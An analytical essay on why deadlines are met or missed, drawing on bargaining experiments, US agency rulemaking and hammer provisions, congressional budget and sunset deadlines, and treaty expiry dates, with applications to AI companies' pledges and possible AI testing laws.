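A bargainer who thinks the other side might concede first has reason to wait, because conceding early gives up that chance. Waiting does little harm until the final moments, when it puts the deal at risk. A negotiation with no result a week before its deadline may therefore still be on course for a deal.

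This reasoning changes if the deadline can move. Suppose a negotiator would get 6 by giving way now and 10 if the other side gave way, and both would get nothing if the talks ended. If the deadline is final and the other side won't move, the negotiator gives way. But if there might be an extension, during which the negotiator expects the other side to give way, waiting is better when the chance of an extension is above 60 per cent. If both sides think like this, neither gives way, and the original date passes without the last-minute concessions that would have produced a deal. The bargaining moves to whichever date the parties believe is final. Roth and colleagues did not test this, because their participants had no way to get more time.

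A firm deadline can also prevent agreement. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, varied how much time bargainers had. Time pressure made little difference to opening proposals, concessions or final terms, but more pairs failed to agree when they had less time, especially pairs whose opening proposals conflicted most. Legislators who refuse any extension will probably lose some laws that would have passed with another month.

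### When rivals stand to lose different amounts

Schelling's travellers at Grand Central Station had no reason to care where they met. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when people have a slight preference. They asked pairs to choose separately between Chicago's Sears Tower and a lesser-known building nearby, with a reward if their choices matched. When the reward was $100 each for either building, about nine in ten people chose the Sears Tower. When one person would get an extra dollar at the Sears Tower and the other would get it at the lesser-known building, only about six in ten chose the Sears Tower.

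In another version, the options were labelled X and Y. Most people treated X as the obvious choice when the payoffs were equal. When the payoffs were unequal, the second player earned more from matching on X, and the first player from matching on Y.

| Payoffs for a match | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
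| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs cut the expected rate of matching from 64 to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. When the difference was ten cents, most people chose the option that was better for their partner, perhaps because they expected the partner to insist on it. When it was a dollar or more, most chose the option that was better for themselves. In both cases, the two players tended to choose different options, although both would have gained from any match.

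AI companies almost never have equal stakes in a common date. A company about to release a new model loses more from an immediate halt than a rival that released one last month, and a company with a large testing team can publish its results sooner than one without. Even if they would all rather act together than not at all, each has to guess whether the others will accept the obvious date or hold out for a more convenient one. Unlike the players in Crawford and colleagues' experiment, however, companies can often talk to each other, and a government or summit host can remove the need to guess by naming one date for everybody. The results are therefore mainly evidence against relying on a date just because it stands out. They also suggest that small concessions to the company with the most to lose may not restore agreement, since matching was poor at every level of inequality in the experiment.

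### From students to companies and states

In the proofreading replication, a participant who found every error would have earned $60 plus a $10 participation fee, while an AI company that delays a product may lose many millions. Larger stakes could make people plan more carefully, but they also raise the gain from breaking a promise, and none of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

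A company can also respond to a deadline in ways a student can't, such as hiring staff, moving engineers from another project or paying an outside auditor. A *forcing function* is a public target meant to make an organisation give a task more staff and higher priority than it otherwise would. Experiments on individuals can't test whether such targets work, so the finding that deadlines didn't help students proofread doesn't show that they fail inside firms. But the executive who announces a company's deadline may not be the one doing the work, and may leave before the deadline arrives.

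The experiments on individuals lasted from about a week to a few months, and the bargaining sessions took minutes. In that time no participant faced an election, a new competitor or a change in the law. The experimenters also fixed the penalties and closing dates, and participants could not lobby them for more time the way a company can lobby a regulator.

Governments' construction projects run late too, over much longer periods. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881, and workers finished the line in 1885. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years after its planned date. Buehler and colleagues cite both as examples of optimism, but also note that a project's backers may deliberately promise an early date to win approval. The students had little to gain by predicting an early finish, but a company trying to persuade legislators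 that no new law is needed has a great deal to gain, so the planning fallacy may explain less of its lateness than of the students'.

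## Deadlines that laws set for government agencies

American federal agencies provide by far the largest counted record of real deadlines. Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which writes regulations that bind the public as firmly as the law does. The agency usually publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and then issues a final rule. Congress can set a deadline for the proposed rule or the final one. Agencies list their planned rules and any legal deadlines in the Unified Agenda, a government catalogue, so researchers can compare the deadlines with the dates the rules came out.

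### How common deadlines are and what they change

Legislators usually know less about a subject than the agency does, so they find it hard to specify a rule's content in advance, but Gersen and O'Connell point out that they can still specify when the rule is due. Legislators also have a political motive for setting deadlines. According to *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws passed from 1995 to 2014, Congress was more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. A majority that expects to lose power wants its rules in place first, so the deadline is partly a commitment device aimed at the next government.

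Yackee and Yackee report in *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016) that fewer than 10 per cent of the rulemakings in Gersen and O'Connell's data had a statutory deadline. Congress tended to set deadlines for the more important rules, and a handful of agencies faced the vast majority of the deadlines.

Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with deadlines worked faster, but only modestly. The agencies also used interim final rules more often, which take legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. Many courts excuse an agency that skips a required procedure because of a deadline, and some examine the content of its rule less closely. But a deadline also helps an agency's opponents get their case heard and win it.

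Deadlines also lead agencies to move staff from rules that have no deadline to rules that do. An agency can therefore meet a deadline by delaying other work, and a count of met deadlines won't show that delay.

### How many dates agencies meet

*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) collected more than 4,300 statutory deadlines from the Unified Agenda for 1995 to 2014. Agencies met 47.4 per cent of the 2,684 deadlines for which compliance could be determined, and missed the rest, more than 1,400.

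His counting rules favored the agencies. He counted an interim final rule as a final rule, and where the records gave only a month, he assumed the agency had acted on the 1st and the deadline fell on the 15th. The agencies supplied the dates themselves, and more than a third of the deadlines were left out, mostly because the records were incomplete or unclear. A rule that an agency never finished has no completion date, so some of the worst failures may be missing from the data.

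Compliance also varied widely by year and by agency. Agencies met over 70 per cent of the deadlines that fell in 2000 but under 35 per cent of those in 2011, although the number of deadlines was similar. By 2011 they were implementing two laws, on health insurance and financial regulation, that each required a great many new rules. Over the whole period, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met 64.5 per cent of its deadlines, while the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met about 40 per cent.

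Congress causes some of this failure by setting deadlines that agencies can't meet. Agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to turn a proposed rule into a final one, plus the time to write the proposal, yet Atherley found a surprising number of deadlines of two years or less. In an extreme case that Mastrodimos describes, Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to decide on a licence for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then repeatedly failed to provide the money. By 2012 the Department of Energy had about $25 million left and needed $14 million a month to support its licence application.

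When an agency misses a deadline, usually nothing happens automatically. Congress in practice can't sue, so its only remedy is to pass another law. Outsiders can sometimes sue. Some federal appeals courts hold that they must order a late agency to act, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., weighs several factors, including the agency's other work, and may let the delay continue.

### Deadlines that courts set

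Agencies are much more likely to meet a deadline when a judge sets it. Atherley found just under 600 court-set deadlines in the same period, and agencies met nearly 80 per cent of them. He infers that agencies give court orders higher priority, and suggests that more court involvement could improve compliance with Congress's deadlines.

However, more than 500 of the court-set deadlines fell on the EPA and the Department of the Interior. Of the ten agencies with the most deadlines set by Congress, these two also performed best on those deadlines. The gap between the two kinds of deadline shrinks when each agency is compared only with itself.

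| Agency | Met, set by Congress | Met, set by courts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 47% | nearly 80% | about 32 |
| EPA | 64.5% | nearly 90% | about 25 |
| Interior | 63% | 81% (Fish and Wildlife Service only) | about 18 |

Courts also set their dates later, when more is known about the work. In July 1993 a union and a consumer group asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a hazardous industrial chemical. OSHA agreed to write a rule but let the work stall. A first lawsuit failed. In 2002 a court ordered OSHA to proceed, but left the timetable to OSHA and the plaintiffs, with an outside panel to settle it if they couldn't agree within 60 days. They agreed that OSHA would propose a rule by October 2004 and issue the final rule by late February 2006. OSHA met both dates, issuing the final rule more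 than twelve years after the request.

Atherley counts such dates as successes. If an agency misses a 2001 deadline set by Congress but meets a 2006 deadline set by a court for the same rule, the count records a failure for Congress and a success for the court, even though the rule came five years late. A judge can ask the agency how long the remaining work will take before setting a date, whereas Congress has to guess before the work begins. Some of the difference in compliance therefore comes from better forecasting.

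Court orders probably have an effect of their own. OSHA had done little on chromium for nearly a decade before it lost in court, and it finished within about three years of the settlement. A court-set deadline also comes with a plaintiff who has already paid lawyers and is waiting for the date, so the agency knows that somebody will almost certainly notice a delay. Judges also resent delays, and in 2018 a federal judge in Maryland warned the EPA that the court "expects and demands that they take seriously the deadlines set by it". Agencies know that judges can punish officials for contempt, though they rarely do.

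This protection depends on someone being willing to sue. Between 2005 and 2015, plaintiffs filed 141 lawsuits over missed deadlines under the Endangered Species Act, covering 1,441 species. Other subjects may lack the well-organised defenders that wildlife has.

### Commands that produced no rule

Atherley's figures include only rules that agencies had listed in the catalogue, while Yackee and Yackee started with the laws. They found 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Department of the Interior new power to write regulations, then searched for any final rule that cited each statute and that the department had proposed by 1990.

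Only 160 of the statutes, or 41 per cent, led to a rule. That low share overstates disobedience, because most of the statutes said only that the department "may" regulate. Of the 72 statutes that ordered it to regulate, 63 per cent led to a rule, compared with 36 per cent of those that said "may". The results barely changed when Yackee and Yackee excluded laws passed after 1980, so the missing rules weren't simply a few years late.

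A staff shortage doesn't fully explain this, because the department kept issuing rules that no law required while leaving some orders from Congress unanswered for twenty years or more. Yackee and Yackee suspect that officials may have disliked the policies, or that later members of Congress no longer wanted them. In the second case, an agency that ignored an old law may have been doing what the current Congress preferred.

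Deadlines seem to have made agencies more likely to issue rules, but the evidence is weak. Only 27 of the 390 statutes contained a deadline, and none of those dated from before 1967. In one of Yackee and Yackee's statistical models, a deadline raised the estimated chance of a rule from 39 to 60 per cent. In their simplest model the effect could easily have been due to chance, and in the two fuller ones it was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. They didn't check whether the rules arrived on time.

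### How a hammer provision works

None of those 390 statutes contained a hammer provision. The best-known hammers are in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Congress wanted companies to treat hazardous waste before burying it, so it told the EPA to write the treatment standards. The agency had missed deadlines under the previous waste law, so Congress also decided what would happen if the EPA was late.

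From 8 November 1986, the law itself would ban companies from burying solvent and dioxin wastes, with narrow exceptions, unless they had first treated them to the EPA's standards. If the EPA had written no standards, the ban would apply even to treated waste.

The EPA had to work through a list of several hundred other wastes in three stages. If it missed either of the first two deadlines, a milder default known as a soft hammer applied. Companies could still put the wastes in landfills, but only in ones with modern protections against leaks, and only after certifying that they had found no practical treatment. If the EPA missed the last deadline, 8 May 1990, the full ban applied.

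Companies that produced waste had the most to fear from a late regulation. A chemical manufacturer usually gains from such a delay because it can carry on as before. Here, a delay would have left it with waste and nowhere legal to put it, so it needed the EPA to finish on time. The EPA would also have had to deal with the resulting disruption.

The agency published its solvent and dioxin rule on 7 November 1986, one day before the ban took effect. In the middle stages it let the soft hammers take effect for some wastes, but it signed the last set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day they were due. Although the 1990 rule met its deadline, a federal appeals court struck down parts of it in 1992.

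The 1984 law set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA, and many had no hammer. One of these required standards for certain underground tanks by March 1985. In a 1986 ruling on that deadline, which Mastrodimos quotes, a court called issuing regulations 16 months late "highly irresponsible". The contrast is only suggestive, because the tank standards may have been harder to write or less important to the agency, but it does compare deadlines set by the same law for the same agency in the same period.

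Congress set a milder consequence for missing a deadline in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which required nutrition labels on most packaged food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to issue final rules by 8 November 1992, or its proposed rules would count as final. The health and agriculture departments were still arguing over the content when the deadline passed, so the proposed rules became law by default until the FDA published its final rules in January 1993.

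This default threatened everyone who hoped to weaken the FDA's proposals by delaying them, but not the FDA itself. Magill, a legal scholar who studied the episode in 1995, concluded that the hammer "strengthened the agency at each stage of the rulemaking process", as Lipton notes in *Statutory Hammers* (2026). A hammer can therefore work against an agency that wants delay or help one whose opponents want delay, depending on the default Congress chooses.

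### Why hammers are rare

To write a hammer, legislators have to agree on the rule that will apply if the agency misses its deadline, but they often give a question to an agency because they can't agree on it or don't know enough to answer it. Magill also pointed out that a hammer can draw staff away from other work and leaves no room for a justified delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) noted that Congress seldom uses hammers. Congress has occasionally used a similar device, automatic budget cuts, to discipline itself.

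Lipton thinks Congress should use many more hammers, which are default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Hammers are traditionally meant to hurry a slow agency, but he is more concerned with their effect on lawsuits. When a court strikes down an ordinary regulation, the industry usually returns to having no rule, so it has little to lose by suing. If a strict default would apply instead, the industry has to consider whether it would prefer that default to the agency's rule.

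He compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards into the law itself. Many would take effect automatically if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders gave the bureau large amounts of data to help it write more workable rules, and in response it adjusted its limits on fees for small loans. Nobody sued, and the mortgage industry later asked the Supreme Court to protect the rules.

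Congress said only that the fees shops pay on debit card purchases must be "reasonable and proportional" to the cost. The Federal Reserve first proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage of the sale. Litigation over the cap has continued on and off ever since, and a court in North Dakota struck it down in 2025. The case is now on appeal.

The comparison supports Lipton's view less clearly than it seems to. Merchants who wanted a lower cap brought the lawsuits over debit card fees, not banks that wanted no cap. The 10-cent default that Lipton suggests Congress should have set would have given merchants even more reason to attack the Federal Reserve's rule, because winning would have brought the fee down to 10 cents. A hammer discourages lawsuits only from the side that fears the default. His two examples also involved different agencies and industries, and the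 mortgage rules followed a financial crisis that had left lenders in a weak position to object.

Lipton lists artificial intelligence among the subjects on which Congress will be tempted to leave the difficult decisions to agencies. A law could require an agency to write testing rules for powerful AI models within two years, and bar companies from releasing such models if the agency missed the deadline. Developers would want the agency to finish, as the chemical companies did, though they would also press it for lenient rules. The 1984 Congress could be fairly sure that solvents would still be dangerous in 1990, but a definition of a powerful AI model might be out of date within two years. The ban would then cover harmless products or miss dangerous ones. Congress might also repeal the ban rather than halt an entire industry.

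Congress could instead reward agencies for being on time. Under a 2025 proposal, courts would review a rule more leniently if the agency had met its deadline. This could motivate an agency that wants its rule to survive a lawsuit, but it would do little to motivate one that would rather not regulate, which is the kind most likely to be late. It would also reduce scrutiny of rules written in a hurry.

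### Agencies that bind their successors

Agencies also set enforceable deadlines for themselves, and Mastrodimos gives several examples in which one administration used such a deadline to constrain the next.

In the last months of the Clinton administration, the EPA proposed a regulation requiring itself to issue a further rule on toxic pollution from vehicles. It finalised the regulation in March 2001, soon after President George W. Bush took office, with a deadline of July 2004 for the further rule. The EPA missed the deadline, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. The agency argued that Congress had only asked it to revise its rules "from time to time", so its own timetable was optional too. The court disagreed because the regulation said that the EPA "shall" act. The agency published the rule in 2007.

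A Department of Energy regulation gave the public 45 days to report technical errors in a finished rule, and then gave the department 30 days to publish it. The Obama administration finished a set of energy-efficiency standards in December 2016, but the Trump administration refused to publish them, saying it was still reviewing them. In 2019 an appeals court ordered the department to publish the standards, and they appeared in January 2020, almost three years late.

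In both cases the deadline saved a policy that the new leadership might have abandoned, but the agency did not issue the rule on time. Cases where agencies met their deadlines may be missing from this record, since nobody would sue over them. Mastrodimos found only a handful of self-imposed deadlines and lawsuits about them.

Judges who enforce deadlines that agencies set in their own regulations rely on a principle from a 1954 immigration case, *Accardi*, that an agency must follow its own regulations. Courts don't always apply it. OSHA's rules gave the agency a few months after a hearing to decide whether to issue a regulation. When it failed to decide on workplace smoking, an anti-smoking group sued. In 1996 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to intervene. It had already ruled that the deadlines Congress set for OSHA were not mandatory, and thought it would be odd to treat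 OSHA's own deadlines as stricter.

An agency can also escape a deadline by changing the regulation that sets it. Repealing a regulation normally requires a public proposal, a comment period and a reasoned explanation, which can take one or two years, so a new administration may run out of time before the deadline. But an agency can succeed even after losing in court. The EPA missed a November 2017 deadline for a federal plan on landfill pollution, and a judge ordered it to act. The agency then wrote a new regulation that postponed the deadline to 2021, and an appeals court held that the order could no longer stand.

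On the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule under which its own existing regulations would expire unless officials reviewed each one by a set date. The Biden administration delayed the rule and then repealed it in 2022, before any regulation had expired.

Deadlines in presidential orders are weaker still. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the law that lets people sue over agency delay does not cover the president, and executive orders normally state that they create no enforceable rights. An official who misses a deadline in one of these orders, including the many on AI, answers only to the president, who can extend the deadline or ignore it.

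### What a binding deadline can cost

The FDA takes its deadlines for reviewing new drugs very seriously. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to deciding most applications within a fixed time. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, so regularly running late would put a large part of the agency's budget at risk.

Drug approvals bunch just before these deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The odds that a manufacturer would withdraw such a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, but so few drugs were withdrawn that the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

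FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the pattern was not statistically significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline, and suggested that the deadline had cut short the final discussions of the drugs' risks.

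Haste is not the only possible explanation. Reviewers take longer over a drug with worrying test results, so risky drugs are more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, even if nobody rushes. The FDA could also meet its commitment by rejecting a drug or asking for more data, so the deadline didn't force it to approve any drug.

A law that gave a regulator 90 days to review a new AI model could put more pressure on reviewers if it let the company release the model when the regulator missed the deadline. Reviewers who still had questions on day 89 would have to find grounds for refusal within a day or let the model through. If the company had to wait for a decision, the pressure would come from the company, which would lose money every day and complain to legislators.

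## Deadlines that legislatures set for themselves

A court can sometimes make an agency meet a deadline set by Congress, but it can't make Congress pass a bill, and Congress can repeal any deadline it has set for itself. Congress's own deadlines are therefore the closest public match to a company's pledge. However, a company's managers can usually move a date alone, while changing an American law normally takes a majority of the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, so 41 senators can block an extension.

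### Annual budgets

Congress funds most federal agencies one year at a time, now through 12 spending bills due by 1 October, the start of the government's financial year. It passed every bill on time for only four of the 50 financial years from 1977 to 2026, most recently 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026). The Pew Research Center found that Congress passed none of the bills on time for 13 of the 15 financial years from 2012 to 2026.

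When Congress doesn't finish its annual spending bills on time, it passes stopgap laws known as continuing resolutions. A stopgap typically funds agencies at about the previous year's rate until a new date and bars them from starting new projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) counted 207 of them from 1977 to 2025, including 21 for 2001 alone. Since 1998, stopgaps have covered an average of 118 days a year. In four of those years, most recently 2025, Congress gave up on the separate bills and used a stopgap to fund most or all of the government for the rest of the year.

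When a budget is late, therefore, Congress has usually postponed the deadline before it arrived. It can keep doing so because a stopgap funding bill does little immediate harm to anyone who could block it. Each party keeps roughly what it had last year and can hope for better terms in a few months.

If Congress doesn't pass a stopgap either, the money runs out. Until 1980 this mattered little, because agencies mostly kept working and Congress approved the spending afterwards. Then the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, concluded in two legal opinions that agencies without funding had to stop most of their work, except to protect life and property. His opinions made the consequences of missing the deadline much harsher without any vote in Congress.

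| When the funding gaps began | Number of gaps | Average length in full days |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1979 | 6 | 11 |
| 1981 to 1990 | 9 | 2 |
| 1995 to April 2026 | 8 | 25 |

In the decade after the opinions, funding gaps were much shorter, and most fell on weekends. That fits the idea that a harsher default makes people act sooner. But Congress could avoid long gaps by passing stopgap bills, and it did not get better at passing its annual spending bills on time. For each fiscal year from 1982 to 1988, it passed no more than four of the 13 on time.

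From 1995, politicians became more willing to let government funding run out. President Clinton vetoed a stopgap funding bill that November because it included higher Medicare premiums, although he knew a shutdown would follow. The shutdown of late 2025 began in a similar way. Senate Democrats would not provide the votes for a stopgap unless Republicans agreed to extend health insurance subsidies, and Republicans refused. The government closed on 1 October and stayed closed for 42 full days.

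The shutdown, the harshest default available, lasted six weeks. The law that ended it on 12 November did not extend the subsidies. It contained three of the 12 overdue annual bills and a stopgap that set a new deadline of 30 January for the other nine. Congress missed that deadline for six of the nine, and the Department of Homeland Security then went without its annual funding for 75 days from February.

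The shutdown lasted so long partly because most of the cost fell on people who had no vote on ending it. Federal staff went without pay while members of Congress kept drawing their salaries. A 2019 law guarantees staff back pay, which is fairer to them but makes a shutdown easier for politicians to tolerate. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, expected most of the lost economic activity to return afterwards. It put the lasting loss from a shutdown ending on 12 November at $11 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cost of government shutdown will be a fraction of Bessent's estimate*. That is about 0.04 per cent of annual national output.

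In the Homeland Security dispute, the default had little effect on its targets, the border and immigration enforcement agencies, because a 2025 law had already given them money to operate. On 30 April, Congress funded the rest of the department but not those two agencies. The Senate majority then funded them for several years through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, so the minority could not block this bill as it could the ordinary one. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* calls this step unprecedented.

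Congress has since gone back to postponing its funding deadline. In September 2026 it passed a stopgap that lasted until 11 December, after the midterm elections. By the end of November, none of the 12 appropriations bills was finished. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who helps write the bills, as "not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done". According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, on 7 December the Senate's leaders wanted to combine a stopgap lasting into early 2027 with several other pieces of legislation, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill.

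Some members of Congress have proposed an automatic stopgap, which would continue last year's funding whenever Congress was late passing a budget. Congress has considered the idea several times but never adopted it permanently. The stopgap would spare federal staff and the public the effects of a shutdown, but anyone who preferred last year's budget to the likely new one would have no reason to negotiate.

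### The automatic cuts of 2011

In 2011 Congress gave itself a deadline and chose a default outcome that it hoped neither party could tolerate. House Republicans had refused to let the government borrow more unless it also cut spending. The Budget Control Act, which President Obama signed on 2 August, raised the borrowing limit, capped annual spending for ten years and created a joint committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to find further savings. The committee's target was $1.5 trillion over a decade, and its deadline was 23 November.

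If Congress did not pass at least $1.2 trillion of savings by mid-January 2012, automatic cuts of about $109 billion a year would begin in January 2013 and run until 2021. Half would come from defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half from domestic programmes, which Democrats wanted to protect. Social Security pensions and some programmes for poor people were exempt.

The committee's leaders announced on 21 November that they had failed. Democrats would not accept large cuts to benefits without higher taxes, and Republicans would not accept enough new taxes. Both parties disliked the automatic cuts, but each compared them with the concession needed to avoid them. If each party would lose 6 from the automatic cuts and 8 from conceding, neither concedes. A compromise in which each lost 4 would be better for both, but each also has a reason to wait and see whether the other concedes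 first.

The cuts would not start until more than 13 months after the committee's deadline, with a presidential election in between, so both parties could wait. Missing the November date had no immediate consequences, and either party might win enough power to rewrite the law on its own terms. As in the theory of renegotiation, a deadline mattered only if people believed it was final.

The election left control of Congress divided. In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's total to about $85 billion. The cuts began on 1 March. Republicans refused to replace them with higher taxes, and Obama refused to rely on other spending cuts alone. Each side could block the other's proposed replacement and preferred letting the cuts take effect to giving in.

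Once the cuts began, neither side was as determined to keep them. In April the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, flights ran late, and within about a week Congress let the agency use other money to bring them back. In December Congress raised the spending limits for the next two years by about $63 billion. It agreed to larger increases in 2015, 2018 and 2019, and from 2018 the limits were higher than the caps it had originally set in 2011, before the automatic cuts. These deals gave Republicans more money for defence and Democrats more for domestic programmes. Some members wanted to keep the cuts in full but lacked the votes to block the deals.

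The default did reduce spending, especially in 2013. One part of it cut Medicare's payments to hospitals and doctors by up to 2 per cent. That cut was originally due to end in 2021, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, although it suspended the cut during the pandemic. Congress could have repealed the cut, but extending it was useful because the extra years counted as savings that could offset other spending.

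### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters hope the date will force legislators to review whether the law works. The clause also helps the law's opponents, who only have to block its renewal instead of finding enough votes to repeal it. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it.

More often, legislatures renew the law or carry on as if it had not expired. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed general sunset laws, under which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. The reviews took a lot of time and mostly closed minor bodies, and about a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its system and has a permanent staff to carry out the reviews. It has closed or merged dozens of agencies since 1977. A sunset date therefore seems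 more likely to produce a real review if staff are assigned to do it.

Congress has a weaker record. Before making a tax credit for research permanent in 2015, it renewed the credit more than a dozen times, often after it had expired. It also keeps funding programmes whose legal authorisation has run out, giving them more than $500 billion in 2024. Stopgap budgets often extend expiring laws too, since members who might oppose a renewal on its own hesitate to shut down the government over it. These examples show how easily an end date can pass without a decision on the merits, though they don't give an overall rate of lapse.

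Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed in June 2026. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and members of both parties have long wanted investigators to get a warrant before searching for them. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

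At first Congress treated the end date like a budget deadline. In April 2026 the House rejected renewals of 18 months and five years, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* describes. Congress then extended the law to 30 April, and later to 12 June. Negotiators seemed to be nearing a three-year renewal with moderate reforms when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was in line for the job. On 5 June a Senate vote to extend it failed, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. The House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and left for recess, and the law expired the next day.

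The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and had last done so on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on it. Companies that refuse to hand over data still risk fines of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", although he thought it irresponsible to take any risk that Congress could have avoided.

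The more serious deadline is therefore 17 March 2027. After that, agencies will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target. Members could let the June date pass knowing they had nine months before the default took full effect, much as the budget committee had more than a year in 2011.

Congress had still not renewed the law by 20 November, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to act before the new Congress met in January. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning them. On 7 December renewal was only a possible addition to the Senate's year-end package. The lapse seems to have strengthened the reformers, since the programme's supporters now have to win a vote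 to restore it, but Congress has not yet passed a new law.

### Who is willing to let the date pass

In these cases, a default changed behaviour only if somebody who could block an extension was willing to let the default happen. Otherwise, Congress moved the date. Letting the default happen did not guarantee success. Senate Democrats accepted a 42-day shutdown and did not get the subsidies they wanted. A group that can start a default may also be unable to keep it going, as happened with the automatic cuts.

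This is hard to use for predicting outcomes because willingness is easiest to see after the date has passed. Before then, every party has a reason to sound determined. Better evidence than a party's statements is whether the default would hurt its own supporters, whether it has accepted a similar default before, and whether the other side has a way around the default, as the Senate majority had with the immigration agencies.

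If a company can extend its own pledge, nobody can block the extension as those 41 senators could, unless the company gives an outside board or a major customer the right to refuse it and that outsider is willing to use that right.

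## Treaties with expiry and completion dates

A government that signs a treaty usually needs the consent of the other governments to change its deadlines. It can still leave the treaty or break it, and a court can rarely make it comply. Treaty deadlines are therefore more binding than those a legislature can rewrite by itself, but less binding than those judges enforce against agencies.

Treaties contain two main kinds of date. An expiry date, like a sunset clause in domestic law, ends members' obligations unless they renew them. A completion date is the day by which members must finish a task, such as destroying a stockpile of weapons, and members that miss it are still obliged to finish.

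### How often treaties expire, and why

In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. Most dated from 1970 to 1999. She found that the typical agreement has a limited duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones did.

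States can usually leave a treaty early too. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reported that 70 per cent of the 234 agreements let a member withdraw and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation in certain circumstances. Only 13 had no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause. The required notice for withdrawal is most often six or twelve months, according to Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*.

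Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that under common conditions an end date makes a commitment credible, even though it also makes the commitment easier to undo. Governments often can't tell how an agreement will affect them in ten years, because prices, technology or the balance of power may change. They may refuse to sign a permanent agreement, or sign it and break it later. But they can often promise to keep to terms for five years and mean it.

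Suppose a state would gain 2 units a year from a treaty for five years, and would then be equally likely to keep gaining 2 a year or to start losing 6. A ten-year treaty that the state cannot leave has an expected value of zero, because the expected loss of 10 in the second half cancels the gain of 10 in the first. A five-year treaty is worth 10, plus an even chance of another 10 if everyone wants to renew. The state will sign the shorter treaty, and while it lasts the other members can see that complying is in its interest.

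The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Members cooperated for decades through a series of short agreements, changing the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

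About 60 per cent of the agreements in Koremenos's sample involved a high degree of this kind of uncertainty, and those were more likely to have an end date, which fits the theory. Agreements with an end date may also be easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no end date, presumably because negotiators fight harder over terms that will bind them indefinitely.

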